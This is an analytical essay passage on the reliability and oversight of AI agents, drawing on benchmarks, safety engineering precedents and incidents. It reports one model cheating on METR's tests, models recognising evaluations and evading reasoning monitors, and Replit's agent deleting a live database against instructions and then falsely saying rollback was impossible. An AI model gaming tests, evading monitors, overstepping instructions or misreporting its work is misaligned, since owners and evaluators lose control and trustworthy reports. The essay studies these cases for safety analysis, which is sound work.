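METR has the best-known measure of how demanding a task agents can complete. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, from some 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). Each model typically attempts each task eight times. For most tasks, METR pays experts to do the work and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the experts took. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish faster than people do.

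Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. Here are three of them, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

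Stronger models have come out since, but METR had not published time horizons for them by then. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only five of which take people that long.

An 80 percent success rate falls short of even level 1, which allows at most one failure in ten. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If its curve (a logistic function of the logarithm of task length) held that far, the early Mythos model would have a 99 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes. But horizons have recently doubled about every 129 days, and METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability. At that rate, the 99 percent horizon would reach three hours in about two years. Both figures are rough extrapolations, but the trend suggests that failure rates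 could fall quickly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that METR credits most of the past growth in horizons to better reliability and error recovery.

Even a perfect score on METR's suite would prove less than the number of attempts suggests, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. If all 1,840 attempts (eight at each of 230 tasks) were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/1,840, or about 0.16 percent. Counting each task once raises the bound to 1.3 percent, and counting each task family once raises it to almost 4 percent. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its earlier work found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

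Cheating makes it harder to know which attempts succeeded. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, for instance by finding the stored answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same software. R&D World reports that the model's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

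METR caught enough of the cheating to see the problem. According to Metavert, its reviewers also judged that at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A company that checks only whether its agent marked the job as done would have counted all of these as successes. METR's outside check also has limits, since OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

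### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory results were accurate, but they didn't represent how the cars behaved on the road.

An AI model may be able to recognise a test without being programmed to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published safety assessment, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz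 quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90 percent of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, only the other 300 are evidence of what it does in use. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent, not the 0.1 percent the testers calculated from all 3,000. If it recognises every test, the testers have no usable sample, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

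A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it. Many employees know when the boss is watching and work equally well when nobody is. A model may also recognise a test simply because the scenario is implausible, for example a company whose employees all have the same surname. But evaluators can't tell from good results whether a model always behaves well or does so only when it suspects a test.

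If an engineer feeds a reactor's pressure channel the signal that a dangerous pressure would produce, its electronics respond as they would in an accident, because they can't distinguish a test from a real one. Developers of AI agents can get closer to this kind of evidence by replaying records of real work and by monitoring agents after release. Monitoring is less useful if the model is good at evading it, so developers would also want checks on what the agent did that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

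### What a formal proof can cover

Testing examines a sample of cases, whereas a formal proof can cover every input a program's specification allows. Engineers write what the program must do in a logical language, then prove that it does so. A separate program can check each line of the proof. The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, runs on safety software that engineers proved this way.

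Until recently such proofs were rare because they took specialists years. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and wrote proofs that a computer could check. A defender of agents could therefore argue that AI will soon supply the proof that testing can't. A small, well-understood program checks whether each proof is valid, so the AI that wrote it doesn't need to be honest or careful.

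This argument works well for the software around an agent. A shop could specify that its payment program must never refund more than $20 on an order or refund an order twice. An AI could write the program and a proof that it meets this specification, and the guarantee would hold whatever the agent asked the program to do. Making proofs easier to produce could make such limits much more common.

A proof requires a precise specification of what to prove, and nobody has one for a helpful reply to an angry customer. A checker can't evaluate even a short rule like "Never delete anything the owner will need", because it depends on what the owner will want next year. An AI could draft a more precise version, but the owner would still have to judge whether it matched what they meant.

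Even a precise specification can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from reality. Engineers might have proved that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its sensor reading passed the limit. The proof would have been valid, but both aircraft would still have crashed because the description left out what happens when the sensor is broken.

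Researchers have also proved properties of learned models directly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of small neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The properties were easy to write down. One was that the network shouldn't advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A language model has billions of parameters and reads ordinary text, and nobody has a comparable list of what it should do with every message.

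### Learned models in protective roles

Standards bodies were slow to accept learned models. IEC 61508 advises against "artificial intelligence fault correction" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, a recommendation that long predates today's models. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, divides AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assure with existing standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. The report gives only guidance, but ISO and the IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

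*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) highlights an arrangement in TR 5469 that puts a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. For example, the AI might run a furnace as efficiently as it can, while a simple device cuts the fuel if the temperature exceeds a fixed limit. Engineers then need to verify only the simple device to a high standard. US law requires a similar separation between control and protection in nuclear reactors. The arrangement works when a few measurements are enough to detect the danger, which is often the case for a furnace but seldom for an agent handling email.

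European law allows safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, but from 20 January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will require an independent body to assess them. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this requirement covers models that stop learning before they go on sale.

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that providers must document such systems, show that they are robust, monitor them after sale and report incidents. The Act doesn't ban fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system, and where relevant the system must have built-in limits it can't override. These duties apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI safety components in products such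 as lifts.

Aviation and nuclear regulators are moving cautiously. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and the agency left more autonomous systems for later. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles recommending more scrutiny for AI that has more autonomy or whose failure would have worse consequences.

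Carmakers have gone further by using neural networks in many automatic emergency brakes to recognise pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. From September 2029, US rules will require automatic braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. No engineer wrote out which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian, so people have specified only part of the trigger. Manufacturers can still test the network on huge numbers of recorded road scenes for which they know the right answer, and the system's only response is to brake. Learned models can therefore be suitable for reflex protection, at least if the task is narrow and failures are easy to recognise.

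For an agent with a broader task, developers have begun to write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing that safety case.

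The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its tests. But they couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had published no analysis of the hazards or of how strict the evidence needed to be.

The reviewers also disputed one of DeepMind's main premises, that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. They pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012. Without anyone hiding anything, the firm sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

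## Stopping, reversing and the cost of a wrong action

Nothing cut Knight Capital's faulty software off from the market. A simple device that blocked all orders after the first $5 million of losses would probably have prevented most of the damage. If it had gone off by mistake, Knight would have lost a few hours of trading. Many people readily accept such devices because they only stop things, whereas an agent mostly starts things, such as payments and email conversations.

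### What counts as a stop

A machine has an *orientation toward stopping* if its action only removes energy or options. A reactor trip ends the chain reaction, and an open circuit breaker keeps current out of a damaged line. An airbag lacks this orientation because it burns propellant to inflate a bag in front of a person.

An action is *reversible* if people can later restore the earlier condition without more expense, effort or harm than they can bear. A stop may be irreversible, and it may also leave the system in an unsafe state.

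SawStop table saws run a weak electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within about five milliseconds. The saw is then safe to leave alone, but the owner has to buy a new brake and usually a new blade.

| Automatic action | Is it a stop? | Can people reverse it? | Does it leave a safe state? |
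|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor trips | Yes | Yes, after checks and a restart | Yes, if cooling continues |
| A saw brake jams the blade | Yes | No, the parts are ruined | Yes |
| A car brakes hard on a clear motorway | Yes | Yes, the driver can speed up again | Not with traffic close behind |
| A fault detector cuts the power to a ventilator | Yes | Only for a few minutes | No |
| An airbag fires | No | No | Usually |

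Cutting the power to a ventilator is as pure a stop as a reactor trip, and it could kill the patient. A stop is safe only if nobody urgently depends on whatever has stopped. (An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so its automation has to keep flying or land.)

### Why a stop is usually easier to justify

Less can go wrong in a system that holds less energy. After a reactor trips, the heat from radioactive decay falls to about half a percent of full power within a day. Engineers still have to plan for that heat, but they have far fewer possible accidents to analyse than when the reactor is running.

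A stop also requires less understanding of the problem. The logic that trips a reactor drops the control rods whether a pump has failed or a pipe has burst. A machine that chose between repairs would need the right diagnosis, and a wrong one could make the accident worse.

Finally, a stop gives people time to take over. An unnecessary trip lasts only until an operator investigates and resets the system, but the effects of a mistaken payment can spread before anyone checks it.

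This last advantage depends on people using the reset properly. ReliabilityFirst is one of six regional bodies that oversee the North American power grid. Its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a tendency among grid companies to hurry to restore power after a trip, switching equipment back on without a thorough diagnosis. If the protection itself was at fault, it may then go wrong again in the same way.

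### How likely a danger must be

No detector is completely reliable, so designers have to decide how likely a danger must be before the machine acts. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false trip and *M* the harm from a missed danger.

If the machine trips, it causes a needless loss only when there was no danger, so the average loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the average loss is p × M. Tripping is better when

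p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the machine should trip when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false reactor trip costs $1 million in lost electricity and a missed danger costs $1 billion. The reactor should then trip when the probability of danger exceeds 1 million divided by 1,001 million, or about 0.1 percent. It should trip even if there is a 99.8 percent chance that nothing is wrong. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and if a false trip costs ten times as much as a missed danger, it rises to 91 percent.

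The formula applies only if a trip prevents the whole loss and costs nothing when the danger is real. If the trip costs F whether or not the danger is real, the threshold is F/M, which is almost the same for the reactor. If the trip prevents the accident only half the time, the saving halves and the threshold doubles to about 0.2 percent.

With a threshold this low, even a crude detector is good enough. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of dangerous readings and 1 percent of harmless ones, and one reading in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million readings, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of its alarms are real, but that is ten times the reactor's threshold, so the reactor should trip on every alarm.

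On a machine where a false trip does as much harm as a missed danger, an alarm should trigger action only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being real. The same detector's alarms fall far short of that threshold, so the machine should ignore them all. The detector would have to raise roughly a hundredth as many false alarms for its alarms to be worth acting on.

A reactor trip requires very little judgement, because an unnecessary trip does little harm compared with the accident it might prevent. Reactor trips are therefore weak evidence that people trust machine judgement. An agent that can do serious damage by acting wrongly has to be right much more often.

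### How often accepted devices act wrongly

Accepted devices do make mistakes, and those made by the protective relays on power lines are among the best documented. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces standards for the continent's main grid. Its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 19,370 protection system operations in 2024 and 1,085 misoperations reported by companies, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. The rate is a little lower in the western part of the grid, which WECC oversees. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent.

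These figures count misoperations, which include late trips and failures to trip as well as unnecessary trips. But *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category.

People cause many of these mistakes long before the relay acts. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39 percent of the misoperations in its region from 2020 to 2024 to human errors such as wrong settings, faulty designs and wiring mistakes left after maintenance. Equipment failures caused another 44 percent, and the rest have unknown or other causes. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) attributes 41 percent of the western grid's misoperations in 2024 to incorrect settings alone. In those cases, as with MCAS, people specified the trigger incorrectly in advance.

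Implanted defibrillators also act wrongly fairly often, usually because they mistake a harmless fast rhythm or electrical noise for a lethal rhythm. *Subcutaneous versus transvenous implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that a patient's risk of at least one inappropriate shock within four years is 6.3 percent for devices with a wire through a vein and 9.6 percent for devices with a wire under the skin. A newer design puts the wire beneath the breastbone. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, 7.1 percent of patients with this design had an inappropriate shock in the first year, compared with 9.8 percent in an earlier trial.

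Many patients with an ICD never need a shock. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one hospital for a median of more than four years. About one in eight received a shock they needed, and inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common, so roughly one shock in six was a mistake. A patient who would accept up to 100 needless shocks to avoid one death would want a shock whenever the chance of needing it is above about 1 percent, and the device does very well by that standard.

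A needless shock is a serious harm. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes the experience as highly distressing and often traumatic. One large trial linked inappropriate shocks to twice the risk of death. The irregular heart rhythms that set off the shocks may explain some of that link, since patients with these rhythms tend to be sicker.

A low threshold therefore doesn't justify false trips that designers could easily avoid. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, 22 percent of the young patients received inappropriate shocks. In 2013, doctors began setting the devices to respond only to faster heart rates and wait longer before shocking. Inappropriate shocks fell rapidly, and the devices treated life-threatening rhythms as reliably as before.

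Defenders of agents can fairly cite these numbers. Society doesn't demand perfection from protective machines, so it would be inconsistent to demand it from an agent whose mistakes are equally easy to correct. Few owners would mind if an agent filed 5 percent of their photographs in the wrong folder. But the same error rate would be disastrous for bank transfers, and the record of relays and defibrillators doesn't justify it there.

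False trips on the grid can also cause harm. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024, 34 involved misoperations, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026). When one line trips, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may not have the capacity to carry it.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

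Voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so whenever their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

High voltage can damage generators and transformers, so protective devices disconnect them when the voltage rises too far. At 12:32:57, one such device tripped a transformer near Granada and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing 727 megawatts near Badajoz disconnected, and within another two seconds, 928 megawatts of wind and solar power had disconnected in several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped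 the protection at the next plant. By 12:33:19, the peninsula's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

Another set of automatic stops in Spain and Portugal then worked as designed but failed to help. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and these emergency systems cut off some customers to restore the balance. Their designers had prepared for a shortage of power, but cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

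Some of the plants should have stayed connected for longer. Power Magazine reports that the panel found some protection set to trip below the limits in the rules, and some devices that tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Other plants may have followed the rules. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that same voltage, which left almost no margin.

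Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that operates Spain's transmission grid, called that June for a review of these protection settings to prevent more incorrect disconnections. Red Eléctrica had an interest in drawing attention to the plants, since controlling the voltage was partly its job. The expert panel found many interacting causes. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's final report as saying that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system".

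Each disconnection put one plant into a safe state but made the grid less safe. Engineers who judge whether a stop is safe therefore have to decide how much of the surrounding system to include, and that decision changes F in the formula. Suppose a false trip costs a plant's owner $20,000 in lost sales, and high voltage could do $2 million of damage to the equipment. The owner's threshold is then about 1 percent. If each false trip also has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a $1 billion blackout, F rises by $1 million and the threshold rises to about 34 percent. The owner doesn't pay for the blackout, so a setting that makes sense for the plant may be far too sensitive for the country.

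The blackout doesn't justify leaving such decisions to people, however. Spain had coils called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended controlling the coils automatically and having power plants adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes. Both kinds of fast automation keep equipment running, and a well-adjusted grid would have needed fewer trips.

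Companies that rely on agents could face a smaller version of the same problem. Pausing one copy of an agent may be harmless, but if a firm runs its orders, payments and deliveries through copies of the same agent, a monitoring system that pauses them all at once stops the whole business.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A reactor's control rods fall so quickly that nobody needs to plan for a reactor that stays half shut down, but an agent's task may have dozens of points at which it could be left half done. Suppose an agent is moving a small online shop to a new web host. It has copied the customer records and redirected visitors to the new site, but hasn't yet connected the payment system. If a monitor stops it there, customers can fill their baskets but can't pay, so finishing the job might be safer than stopping.

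*Pausing* keeps the agent's place in the task, but things can change while it waits. The price of a flight may go up, or a colleague may edit the file the agent was working on. A pause works best just before a step that affects other people, because the agent then leaves nothing half done for them.

*Asking* adds a question to the pause and so returns the decision to a person, much as a reset does. This works only if the agent recognises that it should ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 occasions on which Claude Code stopped work. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them, and to get approval or confirmation before an action in only 11 percent. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

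This suggests that the agent can sometimes tell when it is unsure. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Counting its questions doesn't show how often it should have asked but didn't. The researchers also used Claude to work out why Claude had stopped.

An agent can use the threshold formula to decide when to ask. If an interruption costs the owner $1 and a wrong action would cost $1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1 percent. The real cost of a question is probably more than $1, though, since people who get too many stop reading them. Reactor trips are most useful as a precedent for software that halts an agent without anyone's permission.

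Shopping agents have an obvious place to stop, just before they pay. *Speed is no longer a selling point for AI agents, caution is* (Juknys, 2026) describes a review by the company Decodo of dozens of agents. Only three, all from Amazon or OpenAI, had documentation of both a working checkout and a clear pause before payment. The article is a paid column presenting Decodo's own research, and other agents may have a pause that isn't documented, so this is weak evidence that most shopping agents don't ask before paying.

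*Rolling back* means undoing the steps the agent has taken. Databases have done this for decades with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a bank's computer crashes after it takes $100 out of one account and before it adds the money to another, the database puts the $100 back in the first account.

Long tasks are harder, because other people can't wait hours for a transaction to finish. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, each with a second transaction that compensates for it. If a travel agency's program books a hotel and then can't find a flight, it cancels the hotel. An agent could work the same way, provided its developers have written a compensating step for everything it can do. But some actions can't be fully reversed, such as sending an email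 that the recipient reads before the agent apologises for it.

A hasty rollback can also make things worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight Capital's staff, while trying to stop the flood of orders, removed the new software from seven servers where it was working properly. An old, defective program then started sending orders from those servers as well.

### The deleted database

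The best-known rollback of an agent's work followed an accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. By the agent's account, which may not be reliable, it panicked after seeing empty query results.

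The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

The deletion was reversible because a backup existed outside the agent's control, though people sometimes tell the story as if the data had been lost permanently. The agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered could have done as much harm as its original mistake, since a less persistent owner might have given up. Owners should therefore check the backup system to find out whether an action can be undone, and do so before they need to undo one.

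Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Current agents are much more capable than Replit's was in 2025 and probably follow instructions better, but separate databases protect the live data even when an agent fails to follow instructions.

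### How much of an agent's work people can undo

Advocates of more autonomy for agents reply that accidents like this are rare and that most of an agent's work is easy to reverse. Good evidence supports this. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions in which a model uses software, from customers of its public service. Only 0.8 percent of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

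That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the chance of one occurring grows with the length of the task. If each action had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. These actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so the chance for a typical task is likely to be lower. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every few minutes, while one that tidies up code may never do so.

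The sample also came from a time when people supervised most agents. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the tool calls, but it treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. About half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their work. The researchers examined each call by itself and often couldn't tell whether it was real or part of a test. The share of irreversible actions may well be higher now that agents shop and handle personal email.

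Even so, reversibility greatly weakens the case for human approval. Suppose an agent finds two entries that seem to belong to the same customer and considers deleting one. F is now the cost of deleting a record that the company needed, say $10,000, and M is the cost of leaving a duplicate in place, say $10. The agent should delete the entry only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the entry is a duplicate. If deleted records go into a recycle bin for 30 days and restoring one costs $5, F falls to $5 and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

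This works only if somebody notices the mistake within 30 days. If one wrong deletion in 100 goes unnoticed until the bin is empty, the average cost of a wrong deletion rises to about $105, and the threshold goes back up to 91 percent. Owners who rely on undoing an agent's mistakes therefore also need a way to find them. Some mistakes can't be undone at all. If an agent sends a patient's medical file to the wrong person, deleting the message afterwards doesn't erase what that person has read.

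Irreversible actions are also rare enough that supervising them would take little time. At 0.8 percent, they would make up about eight of every thousand steps an agent takes. If a person spent eight seconds on each, as participants in Yan's experiment did on average, reviewing them would take about a minute. An owner could spend much longer on each and still let the agent take more than 99 percent of its steps without asking.

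Someone still has to decide which steps belong in that small group, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own deletion could be undone. Requiring approval for particular tools, such as those that send messages or make payments, would be safer than relying on the agent's judgment. Such a rule would miss some cases, because the harm may depend on the circumstances in which a tool is used. Renaming a file is usually easy to undo, but if another company's system looks for that file at midnight and doesn't find it, a payment may fail before anyone changes the name back.

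## Accepted machines that do more than stop

Some accepted machines fly, land, drive and trade without a person's prior approval, even though nobody can undo a landing or a collision the way they can rename a file back. These machines are the hardest cases for anyone who answers the precedent argument by saying that accepted machines are narrow, specified in advance, verified and built to stop things.

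### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or stare at a target too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the ground. This is reflex protection, because engineers fixed the trigger and the response in advance and there is no time left to wait for the pilot. Auto GCAS has to steer the aircraft, because a jet in a dive can't stop the way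 a reactor can shut down by dropping its control rods.

The system's designers ranked avoiding the ground third among its goals, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system does nothing if there is doubt that the danger is real or that pulling up would help, as the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains. The engineering paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

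A reactor's protection does the opposite and trips when in doubt, because a false trip costs so little. A needless five-g pull in close formation or in combat could kill people, so Auto GCAS has to be much surer of the danger. It gets that certainty by waiting until the last moment. A pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would nearly always have pulled up by then, so the fact that this one hasn't is strong evidence that something is wrong. (MCAS, by contrast, acted again and again on one faulty sensor.)

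The US Air Force approved the system after years of testing in the aircraft that would carry it. Air Combat Command reports that the tests, which ended in the autumn of 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of failure was below about 0.18 percent, provided the test dives resembled real emergencies. But deliberate dives are a poor test of how often a system will interfere with ordinary flying. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later adjustments to the path predictions and altitude margins, partly to reduce nuisance activations.

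Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Nobody can prove that every one of these pilots would have crashed without the system, but some almost certainly would have. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and came round after the system had begun recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system went more than eight years without a crash of this type.

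Militaries are still adding Auto GCAS to more aircraft. The US Navy will install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported on 2 December that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s. Each new type of aircraft needs its own integration and flight tests, because a Super Hornet doesn't climb out of a dive the way an F-16 does.

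### An emergency landing without a pilot

Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, but Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, can fly for many minutes and has to choose an airport, which its designers couldn't do in advance. It takes over if someone on board presses a button or the pilot stops responding. It then compares the airports within reach by distance, runway length, weather and terrain, picks one, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands, and stops the aircraft.

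The Federal Aviation Administration first certified Autoland in 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop, and approvals for other models have followed one at a time. Autoland won an aviation prize for 2020, and the citation, quoted in King Air magazine, describes it as the first certified system to "safely fly and land an aircraft without human intervention" in an emergency.

Autoland's first emergency came on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver, without passengers, in a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200 that had been fitted with Autoland ten months earlier. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, where a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes and may not notice the decline. Autoland activated automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and landed there without injuries, according to FLYING's *Garmin’s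 Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*.

Both pilots were conscious. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, a decision FLYING attributes to the complex flying conditions. Early accounts were confused because the aircraft had declared an emergency by itself. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) carried the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, which sounded as though nobody was able to fly.

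Two professionals were watching the landing and could have disconnected Autoland, so it was not strictly unsupervised. That makes it weaker evidence for autonomy than the headlines suggested, although Autoland flew the plane just as it would have with nobody at the controls. It is also only one landing, and people who trust Autoland are relying on the tests done before certification.

Autoland shows that society will accept a machine that acts for a long time, without a split-second deadline, and chooses among options nobody listed for that flight. But it's an unusually easy case for the rule that a machine may act alone if it does better than the supervising human, because when the only pilot has collapsed, the alternative is a passenger who can't fly. A landing system that failed one time in ten would still be worth having on that aircraft, but nobody would accept it on a scheduled flight.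 When an AI agent's owner is busy or asleep, the work can usually wait until they are available.

### Driverless taxis on city streets

Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers all day with nobody in the driver's seat, so they operate autonomously in ordinary traffic, not only in emergencies. Learned models identify other road users from camera, radar and laser data and predict how they will move, and the software then picks a path. No engineer wrote a rule for what the car should do when a cyclist swerves around a delivery van in the rain. In unusual situations the software can request information from a remote employee, but it keeps driving the car.

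The case for allowing this is statistical. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an outside comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736 crashes.

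Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. That is 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places, who would have had about 200. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

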